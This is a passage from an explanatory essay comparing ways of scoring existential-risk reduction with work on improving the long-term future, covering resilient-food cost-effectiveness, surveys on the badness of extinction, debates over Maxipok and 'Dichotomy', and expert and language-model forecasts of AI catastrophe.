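| Expected loss from war per year | 0.25% | 0.035% |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Expected loss from shortfalls per year | 0.39% | 0.0003% |

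The two versions give nearly the same chance of nuclear war, but their estimates of the loss it would cause differ sixfold. For food shortfalls, their estimates of the long-term loss differ by a factor of more than 400. As a result, shortfalls matter at least as much as nuclear war in the survey version and hardly at all in Sandberg's. For disasters like these, estimates of severity can differ much more than estimates of probability.

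The survey version assumed that a programme of planning and research costing about $80 million would avert 30% of the long-term loss from either disaster. Sandberg assumed that a $40 million programme would avert 20% of the loss from war and 30% of the loss from shortfalls.

For AI, the model used an existential risk of about 5%, the average of its two methods, and treated an AI catastrophe as the loss of everything. It assumed that about 500 safety researchers would be working by the time dangerous systems arrived, that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, and that each extra researcher would cost $6 million over a career. The next table shows the ratio of resilient foods' cost-effectiveness to that of AI safety, and the model's probability that resilient foods were more cost-effective.

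| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| The whole programme, on average | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The last dollar of the programme | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

These ratios depend heavily on the low estimate of AI risk. If the risk were 20%, as in the running example, AI safety would look about 3.7 times as cost-effective. The last dollar spent on resilient foods would then be only 1.6 times as cost-effective as AI safety in the survey version and about equal to it in Sandberg's.

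The survey is also weak evidence. Only 8 of the 32 researchers answered, and 4 of those 8 were affiliated with ALLFED, which works on resilient foods and ran the survey. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that this could have made the foods look better. They also acknowledged that the confidence percentages leave out the largest uncertainty, whether anyone can predict effects on the far future.

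The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, with overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest evaluator thought it absurd on its face that $86 million could avert about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, especially since the model assumed that supply chains would survive. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low. The evaluator also objected to reporting results mainly as a multiple of AI safety's cost-effectiveness, since a poor estimate for AI could make a mediocre food programme look excellent.

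In reply, the authors said that their median result for spending $100 million was equivalent to reducing existential risk by 500 basis points per billion dollars, or $2 million per basis point. But the figure they started from, a gain of 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the future's potential per dollar, comes to 2,000 basis points per billion, or $500,000 per basis point. Both prices are at least 50 times lower than Zhang's lowest. The conversion treats a small loss of potential as equivalent to a small chance of losing everything, so both are really prices for future value.

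How much a collapse would cost depends largely on whether people would recover, and there is little direct evidence, because no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. Denkenberger and colleagues gave several reasons why recovery might fail:

- People have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and minerals.
- The climate may not be as stable as it was when civilisation first developed.
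- The trauma might permanently reduce trust or make a later totalitarian regime more likely.
- Powerful AI might lock in worse values that the catastrophe had produced.
- A natural disaster might finish off the survivors if recovery took long enough.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Most radioactive fallout rains out within days, and people have lived in Hiroshima and Nagasaki continuously since the bombings. Most infrastructure and industry would still work after a disaster that only blocked the sun. Food would be the main problem. According to one estimate, 90% of those who survived the war itself would starve if the sun were blocked for five years and they had only today's food stocks. That estimate does not establish whether the remaining 10% would rebuild.

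The answer may differ if the infrastructure fails too. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison for a disaster that shuts down electricity and industry. It finds a 50% to 88% probability that spending $40 million on planning for such a disaster would be more cost-effective than AI safety research.

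### How bad people think extinction is

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because only extinction would end humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and everyone dying from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying or the step from 80% to everyone dying was worse. The table gives the share who chose the second step, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

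| What participants read | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| A reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors eventually reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer, but many gave a different one when the question drew their attention to the future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. People who worked on reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad. In a post about the results, Schubert (2019) suggested that opinions on the subject may be unusually unstable, partly because most people have not thought about it much.

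Parfit's question roughly tests how severe people think the smaller catastrophe is. Anyone who finds extinction uniquely bad must think it destroys less than half as much value as extinction would. Counting only deaths, it is 80% as bad. If the collapse in the earlier example were also 80% as bad as extinction, project B would do more than four times as much good as project A. A is better only if the collapse destroys less than a fifth of the future's value, so finding extinction uniquely bad is not enough to favour A.

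In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of participants in the United States and 70% in China thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. Americans thought the probability would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority, and Chinese participants thought it would have to be 40%.

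When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. In a separate survey that asked Americans to rank eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the stakes clearer. They asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same question about extinction. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how participants ranked extinction against other issues. A short course on multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change their priorities either.

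## Improvements in the quality of the future

In the running example, a project that lowers AI risk from 20% to 19% raises the expected value of the future from 0.076 to 0.07695. Another project could do as much good by raising *F* from 10% to 10.125% while leaving the risk unchanged. The second project scores zero in percentage points, relative risk reduction and survival gain because it doesn't make survival more likely.

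*Beyond Existential Risk* gives examples of such projects. Governments could agree that treaties on space resources and the rights of digital minds will expire unless renewed, or temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space. Both measures are meant to stop people from making bad rules permanent before thinking them through.

A project that improves the future without making a catastrophe less likely should score zero on a measure of risk reduction. That score is misleading only if a funder treats it as a measure of all the good the project does. But a high score on a measure of the future's value could also be misleading, if nobody today can predictably make the far future better. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), held in March, asked users whether extra work does more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value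 of futures where we survive.

### The case for Maxipok

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome. He had written earlier that utilitarians who want to maximise total happiness should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so one odd case, such as the strong world government described above, doesn't refute it.

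MacAskill and Assadi therefore tested a weaker version: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the most good possible overall might have to achieve at least 88% of the most good possible through survival alone.

Supporters can defend this by appealing to Dichotomy, which implies that the only way to improve the future is to move it from the near-worthless group to the near-best one. They can also argue that the effects of everything except a catastrophe eventually fade, as the effects of most historical events seem to.

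Dichotomy supports work on reducing existential risk, but not necessarily work on preventing extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction this century. If humanity avoids it, there is a 10% chance of a future worth 1 and a 90% chance of getting locked into a worthless one before 2100. The worthless futures count as existential catastrophes, so *S* is only 8% and *F* is 100%. Eliminating extinction would raise *S* by 2 points, while making every surviving future a good one would raise it by 72. The second gain is 36 times the first, as it would be with an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%, but here percentage points of existential risk fully count the gain from improving the future's quality.

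### Do futures fall into two groups?

Bostrom suggests that good civilisations would keep improving. If so, a civilisation able to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. Rising wealth is one reason to expect this. People soon tire of extra luxuries, but someone who wants to do good can always find more good to do. As people become enormously rich, even those who care only a little about morality might spend almost all of their extra wealth on doing good.

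MacAskill and Assadi replied that some selfish desires don't fade. A person might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems for the sake of collecting them. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Those who do spend their wealth on moral aims may have the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to their god.

A low upper limit on value would also produce two groups of futures. Suppose the value of a future is tanh(*x*), where *x* is total wellbeing and tanh is a curve that rises quickly from zero, then flattens out just below 1. If the common-sense utopia has an *x* of 2, its value is 0.96. A civilisation a billion times larger could add only 0.04, so most decent futures would be close in value to the best.

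This defence works only if the limit is neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, most surviving futures fall far short of it. If it is so low that the world has nearly reached it already, a long future can add little. The limit also applies to the whole universe, including any aliens. If they are numerous, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over so small a range, so someone who believes in the limit should act much like someone who doesn't.

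A limit on how good the future can be also creates a problem if there is no limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi thought a hell ten times as large might well be ten times as bad. Humanity could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If badness grows with size in this way, and one happy solar system nearly reaches the upper limit, the worst possible future is more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as far below zero as the best is above it. Even a tiny chance of that future would make survival bad on average, so Maxipok would be the wrong rule.

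(Their argument includes a gamble between a hell and a technology that has a probability *p* of ending civilisation painlessly, but otherwise makes the hell ten times larger. They say that the technology is worth using if *p* is below 0.1. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, *p* would have to be above 0.9.)

The last argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of matter and energy may be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use. A civilisation would then either find that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that pleasure may not vary so widely.

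MacAskill and Assadi also described a hypothetical choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years that feel like nothing. Three days is less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years doubts that the best experience is a thousand times better. They remained agnostic because people did not evolve to be as happy as possible.

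Their best argument against Dichotomy, which does not depend on any of this, is that different groups may divide up space and only some of them may use it well. Suppose the groups that use it well control 30% of the resources, and everyone else achieves a thousandth as much per unit of resources. The future is then worth about 0.3, which is in neither the low group of futures nor the high one. Raising the good groups' share from 30% to 31% would add about 0.01 without preventing any catastrophe. The argument fails if one group takes everything, but defending Dichotomy then requires some other reason to think that this group's aims would be either perfect or worthless.

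MacAskill and Assadi added that someone unsure whether futures fall into two groups should, on average, expect them to be spread out. They acknowledged that this might not follow if far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. But giving a view extra weight because of its stakes has no natural stopping point, because one can always imagine a view on which the best use of resources is ten billion times as good as the rest.

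### Why surviving futures might fall short

The *Better Futures* essays argue that most futures are probably near the bottom of the scale, although futures could be spread out and still mostly be near the top. In the forum's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), a written discussion held during the debate week, MacAskill said that if value is proportional to resources, a civilisation could lose most of the possible value by settling only a small part of the space it could reach or by using the resources it has badly.

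Such losses can multiply. Suppose a civilisation scores 60% of the maximum on each of five things, such as how much of space it settles and how it treats digital minds. If the value of the future is the product of these five scores, it is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8% of the maximum.

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* compares today's rich countries to Cockaigne, a mythical land of plenty where nobody grew old. A medieval peasant might think that people in rich countries already live there, yet these countries are far from perfect. A future that looks like utopia to us could fall short in the same way. The comparison is a reason to expect room for improvement, but it is not a reason to put *F* at 10% rather than 50%.

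A future that achieves only a small fraction of the best feasible value need not be bleak. Moorhouse points out in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a world worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible future could still be vastly better than today's, and that its joy and freedom would be just as real (Tremlett 2026).

### Neglected but hard to improve

MacAskill and Trammell estimated that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival, counting both money and labour and adjusting for quality. Their main reason is that most people badly want to stay alive. At about $10 million per statistical life, Americans would pay about $3.3 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, while hardly anyone would pay to make sure that distant star systems are put to good use.

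Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate week, doubted that the official figure could be applied at this scale, because agencies use it to choose among much smaller safety measures. His objection applies to the trillions, but not to the claim that people care more about their own survival than about distant star systems. Another participant pointed out that almost every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for a world transformed by AI.

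MacAskill and Trammell also guessed that quality work is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival work. They called this their least certain estimate, and gave several reasons for pessimism:

- A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules about AI rights or space need many governments to agree.
- Some people would resist. Those who benefit from AI labour may not want AIs to have rights, even if granting them would be better in the long run.
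- Some of the problems will arise only after AI has become very powerful. Work done now may turn out to be irrelevant, and AI may do most of the useful work later.
- A new field takes years to produce results, so it may be too late if superintelligence comes first.

Few people do this work because the public has little interest in it. That may leave easy progress to make, but it also makes the work difficult, since anyone who tries must persuade others to care.

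Their main reason for optimism is the history of AI safety. A decade ago the field seemed hopeless, with almost nowhere to work or donate outside two institutes, and they were very sceptical of it themselves. It now has dozens of organisations. But one field that did better than expected is weak evidence of how many other unpromising fields will do the same. They suggested starting with small versions of the later problems, such as who owns an asteroid's resources, since the answer might set a precedent for other star systems.

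David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that improving the quality of the future is significantly less tractable, because the long-term future is complex, evidence is scarce and reliable interventions are hard to identify. Several voters in the forum's *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett 2025) gave tractability as their reason for preferring to prevent extinction. One of them, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable.

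Multiplying scale, neglectedness and tractability gives the value of an extra dollar of quality work relative to survival work. For scale, the table uses MacAskill and Trammell's lowest ratio, the ratio from their main example and the one they settled on.

| How much larger the quality problem is | 10 times as neglected, 100 times less tractable | The two cancel | 100 times as neglected, 10 times less tractable |
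|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 0.19 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 36 times | 3.6 | 36 | 360 |
| 100 times | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

MacAskill and Trammell thought differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancelled out, so a scale ratio of 100 would make an extra dollar of quality work 100 times as valuable as one of survival work. They concluded only that the two kinds of work were at least broadly comparable in value, which is wise given how rough the guesses are. If quality work is 10 times as neglected as survival work, an extra dollar does more good in survival work only when quality work is more than 1,000 times less tractable (with a scale ratio of 100) or more than 19 times less tractable (with a scale ratio of 1.9).

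### Which worlds get saved?

The calculations so far have treated the chance of survival and the quality of the future as unrelated. But a world that comes close to destroying itself may be badly run in other ways. If so, preventing a catastrophe tends to save worlds that are worse than average.

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

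| State of the world | Probability | Expected flourishing | Risk of catastrophe | Share of all catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 50% | 19% | 2% | 5% |
| Badly run | 50% | 1% | 38% | 95% |

The average flourishing is 10% and the average risk is 20%. Now suppose you learn that a catastrophe would have happened if your project had not stopped it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is badly run is

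(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%

Expected flourishing is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. A percentage point of survival is worth 0.00019 instead of 0.001, about a fifth as much. A point of *F* is now worth about 42 times as much as a point of *S*, up from 8 times.

The true discount in this example is slightly larger. The 10% is an average over both states before anyone knows whether humanity survives, but *F* is the expected value if it survives. Humanity is more likely to survive in the well-run world, so *F* is about 12%, and a point of survival is worth about a sixth of what *S* × *F* suggests.

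The discount also depends on the project. It applies in full if the project removes the same proportion of the risk in both states, since 95% of the catastrophes prevented are then in the badly run world. A project that removes one percentage point in each state would save worlds with an average flourishing of 10%, so MacAskill and Trammell's discount would disappear. Deflecting an asteroid reduces risk equally in both states, because how well people govern themselves doesn't affect whether an asteroid is on its way. Preventing a war fought with engineered diseases probably doesn't reduce risk equally in both.

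Trammell argued in a 2018 post, *Which World Gets Saved*, that the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on the future of the worlds where preventive work makes the difference, and that these worlds may not be typical.

The correlation could even make preventing catastrophes harmful. If the badly run world had a value of −2% and the well-run one 22%, the average would still be 10%, but the worlds saved from catastrophe would average −0.8%. MacAskill and Trammell thought something like this was plausible on some moral views, because a world at high risk of catastrophe might also be at high risk of astronomical suffering.

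MacAskill and Trammell also gave an argument for the opposite correlation. Nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computing power can produce. If it can produce a great deal, AI will become dangerous faster, which raises the risk of a takeover, but the same computing power could also support far more good. The worlds saved from AI would then tend to be those with the most to gain. If the state with the 38% risk had 19% flourishing and the state with the 2% risk had 1%, the worlds saved would average 18.1% flourishing, and a point of survival would be worth almost twice as much as it first seemed. They found the argument about badly run worlds stronger, but thought the question was debatable.

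One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* suggested that competition could also produce this opposite correlation. Competition among scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, but it also drives AI risk, so a world under a single ruler might be safer but less good. MacAskill agreed about the history but was unsure whether the same would be true in a world with advanced AI, and said he felt torn about centralisation.

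Another reader objected that the risk from AI depends heavily on how hard AI is to control, which has little to do with whether people would use it well. MacAskill replied that in a well-run world, someone else would probably have reduced the risk already, so if your project made the difference, the world is probably badly run. This argument is stronger when the project is an obvious precaution that a competent government would have taken than when it is a technical discovery that nobody else was close to making.

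### Will the improvements last?

The second defence of Maxipok is that extinction is permanent and other changes are not. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that improvements to values and institutions would fade over time. Survival could have nearly permanent effects if the time of perils hypothesis is true. Mogensen asked MacAskill whether the case for improving the quality of the future depends on something making those improvements permanent soon.

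MacAskill answered that such a lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways it could happen. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, store backups and check that its goals had not drifted. Or the first group to settle each star system could keep it forever, because the distances between stars might make it much easier to defend than to attack.

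Such events could also make temporary changes permanent. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, build advanced AI during those twenty years, and never have to give up power.

Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in. But work on quality can be worthwhile even if lock-in is uncertain. With an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%, a percentage point of *F* that has a one-in-eight chance of lasting is worth as much as a point of *S*. For someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred, quality work would have to be much cheaper per point to be as good a use of money.

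One voter in the *Discussion Thread* thought that attempts to shape politics, economics or AI welfare would be almost meaningless within 20 years, and asked for a future-focused project from 20 years ago that still matters. The abolition of slavery and votes for women have lasted far longer, but campaigners won them mainly for people who were already alive. These reforms show that moral change can persist for a century or two, but the calculations assume millions of years.

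If the effects of everything except extinction do fade over time, Maxipok is still not the right rule. MacAskill and Assadi pointed out that funders should then maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. A civilisation run by AI would count, so work to prevent an AI takeover would score zero, even if the takeover would kill every human. Most supporters of Maxipok want such work to score highly.

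### Who is on which side?

The votes in the March debate are hard to interpret because people disagreed about what they were voting on. The organisers had defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. Cotton-Barratt thought that, under this definition, almost all work on existential risk from AI was about improving futures where "we" survive, since the AI would still exist. He therefore voted against prioritising extinction prevention, although he thought AI risk deserved the most attention. William Kiely thought the definition completely changed the meaning of the statement, so he ignored it and voted fairly strongly in favour.

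The participants' estimates of extinction risk this century varied just as widely. Moorhouse put it at much less than 1%, and MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the risk of extinction at about 90% without a moratorium, partly because he did not expect the AI that replaced us to matter morally.

jackva, another forum user, thought the whole debate had little practical use because few projects predictably affect only survival or only quality. This is a fair criticism of asking people to choose a side.

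### Whose better future?

Tremlett preferred preventing extinction partly because he was morally uncertain and knew of no other way to shape the future that as many moral views support. He thought futures he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. Kenneth Diao replied that this reasoning is self-defeating, because it suggests that the future will be bad, which leaves little reason to protect it.

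People who doubt that the future will be good have a reason to prefer work on improving it. One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, who feared that survival might turn out badly, argued that improving the future is good either way. But a particular attempt to improve it can easily backfire. For example, another reader said that giving digital minds legal rights might protect them from abuse but could also leave humans outnumbered and powerless.

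Uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms quickly reduces its value. If a project has a 55% chance of raising *F* by one point and a 45% chance of lowering it by one, the expected gain is 0.1 points. When *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, that gain is worth as much as raising *S* by 0.8 points, which is a tenth of what the project would be worth if it were certain to succeed.

Some disagreements about which futures are better would remain even if everyone could predict the results. In the April 2026 thread, Moorhouse described one between people who think a great future must be recognisably human and carry on our values, and people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to avoid obvious catastrophes, so they could agree on how many percentage points of risk a safety project removes. But they might give opposite scores to a project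 that helped AIs inherit the world.

Unlike most longtermists, Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, did not think that creating happy people makes the world better, but he wanted anyone who does exist to have a good life. On this view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people alive at the time, while improving the future could benefit astronomically many others. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do now changes who will exist later, so improving the future would not make any particular future person better off. St Jules replied that some versions of his view prefer a future with happier people to one with different, less happy people.

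Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser, suggested that attempts to change the long-term future are power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. A voter in the *Discussion Thread* similarly worried that if utilitarians secure 5% more of the universe for their aims, everyone else gets 5% less. The utilitarians would record this as a gain in *F* and the others as a loss. Preventing extinction involves much less of this conflict, which gives percentage points a practical advantage for any funder that needs support from people with different values.

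MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, his term for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without anyone having to decide now what that future is. In such a society, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully while keeping their options open. However, a supporter of "humanity forever" might not want to keep open the option of handing the world to AI.

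A reader in the April thread asked why anyone should aim for a near-best future they will probably miss, instead of making steady improvements from where they are now. Moorhouse answered that aiming high is a rule of thumb, like Maxipok, and is useful only if it leads to roughly the same choices as maximising expected value. The two might lead to different choices. Suppose that giving one group all the power has a 10% chance of producing a future worth 1 and otherwise produces one worth 0, while dividing power reliably produces a future worth 0.15. Concentrating power gives the better chance of a near-best future but has the lower expected value, 0.1 rather than 0.15.

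## Whether the scores can be estimated and understood

A funder who wants to maximise expected value needs to know how large the risk is, how much a project lowers it and how good the future will be. Some measures need fewer of these estimates than others. Suppose a project would certainly remove 5% of the AI risk, but that risk could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and a future without a catastrophe could be worth anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5. If there are no other risks, the scores have these ranges:

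| Score | Uncertain numbers it needs | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI risk removed | None | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Percentage points removed | AI risk | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| Survival gain | AI risk | 0.05% | 1.25% | 25 |
| Fraction of future value | AI risk and value of the future | 0.0005 points | 0.5 points | 1,000 |

The share of AI risk removed has no error here only because it leaves out both uncertain numbers. A funder still needs those numbers to work out how much good the project does.

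The thousandfold range assumes that both numbers are at their lowest together or at their highest together, which is unlikely if they are independent. If each range is a 90% interval and the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the result spans a factor of

exp √[(ln 20)<sup>2</sup> + (ln 50)<sup>2</sup>] ≈ 140

The same thing happens in NunoSempere's estimate of what AI safety research costs. NunoSempere assumes that the field has removed 0.01 to 2 percentage points of risk, and that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in it for 3 to 7 years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. Combining the extremes gives $0.3 million to $10.5 billion per basis point, a 33,000-fold range. The model's range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, or about 700-fold. That is still wider than the widest input, which spans a factor of 200, although NunoSempere remarked that multiplying many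 wide ranges often produces a narrower one.

The average result also depends on whether the uncertain numbers are correlated. Suppose the AI risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and the value of the future is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. If the two are independent, the project gains 0.13 points of future value on average. The average gain falls to 0.0175 points if the high risk always comes with the poor future, and rises to 0.25 points if it always comes with the good future.

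### When errors cancel

An error that affects two projects equally doesn't affect the choice between them. If one project removes 5% of the AI risk and another removes 2%, the first does 2.5 times as much good, however large the risk is and however good the future will be. Comparing an AI project with a pandemic project requires estimates of both risks, but not of the future's value if each catastrophe would destroy all of it. A funder does need to estimate that value when comparing survival work with work on the future's quality. Comparing survival work with bed nets requires estimates of both the size of the risk and the value of the future.

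Even a shared number cancels only if it doesn't affect how well each project works. Suppose again that the AI risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%:

| | Project X | Project Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share removed if the AI risk is 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Share removed if the AI risk is 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Average share removed | 4% | 4.5% |
| Average points removed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Project Y removes the larger share of the risk on average but fewer percentage points, because it works best when there is little risk to remove. A funder should average the percentage points removed rather than the shares.

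### Ten ways to estimate a project's effect

So far the project's effect has been a given, but in practice it may be the hardest number to estimate. NunoSempere reviewed ten methods:

| Method | How it would work | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Try the project in some copies of the world and not in others | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Divide the credit by comparing every combination of contributors | Even more impossible | No |
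| Natural experiment | Compare people who just got into a fellowship with people who just missed | Unlikely | No |
| Direct estimate | Estimate the chance of success at each step towards a lower risk | With effort | Maybe |
| Relative values | Ask several people how much one project is worth compared with another | Yes | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs | Count research papers, insights or policy work, adjusted for quality | Yes | Yes |
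| Sanity checks and thresholds | Look for a fact that settles the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders | Use an existing fund's standard as a benchmark | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Rely on a grantmaker's judgment | Yes | In moderation |
| Impact rubric | Add up scores on a checklist | Yes | No |

Only a direct estimate gives percentage points without further conversion. Suppose a safety method has a 30% chance of working, AI developers have a 20% chance of adopting it if it works, and adoption would remove a tenth of the AI risk. The expected relative reduction is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%. If the AI risk is 20%, that is a reduction of 0.12 percentage points. NunoSempere warned that other people may not accept such guesses, and that an estimator who makes enough of them may not accept them either.

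Intermediate outputs are easier to count, but a funder comparing papers with policy work must still judge how much each contributes. Rubrics hide this problem, since a project that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as valuable. Copying other funders can be circular if they are copying too. NunoSempere noted that the Long-Term Future Fund, which focuses on AI risk, spent only about an hour on each grant.

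A threshold is useful because the estimator only has to decide which side of it a project falls on. At Zhang's lowest price, $100 million per basis point, a $1 million project has to remove at least one microdoom. If every plausible estimate exceeds that, narrowing the range would not change the decision.

How an estimator averages the results can matter as much as the method. In NunoSempere's model of AI safety research, the median cost is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $93.8 billion because the field has achieved almost nothing in some of the possible cases. The model also gives an average of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or $7.4 million per basis point. A funder with a fixed budget should use this last figure, because the goal is to remove as much risk as possible on average.

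### What forecasters say about AI

Every score except the share of AI risk removed also needs an estimate of the risk itself. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

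The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public from May and June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that takes the median of four leading language models' forecasts for a similar event.

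| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | The same | None | 10% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | Death of more than 10% of people | 2030 | 0.3% |
| | | 2050 | 2% |
| | | 2100 | 5% |
| Four language models, September 2026 | Death of at least 10% of people | 2030 | 0.47% |
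| | | 2050 | 6% |
| | | 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

The same panel of experts put the risk by 2050 at 2% or 62%, depending on how bad an event had to be to count. The percentage-point reduction also depends on the deadline. A project that removes 5% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people removes 0.015 percentage points if the deadline is 2030 and 0.25 if it is 2100.

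Individual answers vary widely, which the medians don't show. The middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. A funder who treats each researcher as equally likely to be right would use the mean, which is more than three times the median. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a self-selected Harvard audience answered a nearly identical question more than two years later. Its median answer before the talk was ten times as high as the researchers'.

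The language models agreed much more closely, with the middle 90% of their answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement doesn't make their answers more reliable. Kauk thought they probably echoed human writing, including published surveys, and found that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models on the dashboard forecast a wider range of events, and in July 2026 a model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark. But the dashboard models' estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 still ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and nobody can yet check forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

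The experts' answers also depended on how fast AI improves. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this roughly a fivefold increase, although for catastrophes by 2030 the increase is about twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century is about 30% if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Removing 5% of the AI risk would therefore remove about 1.5% of total risk in the slow case and 3.4% in the rapid one.

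Other surveys set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. According to the University of Queensland (2026), a global collapse of democracy and civil rights also counted, and the figures assume that nobody acts to reduce the risks. None of these percentages can serve as the starting risk in a calculation about extinction.

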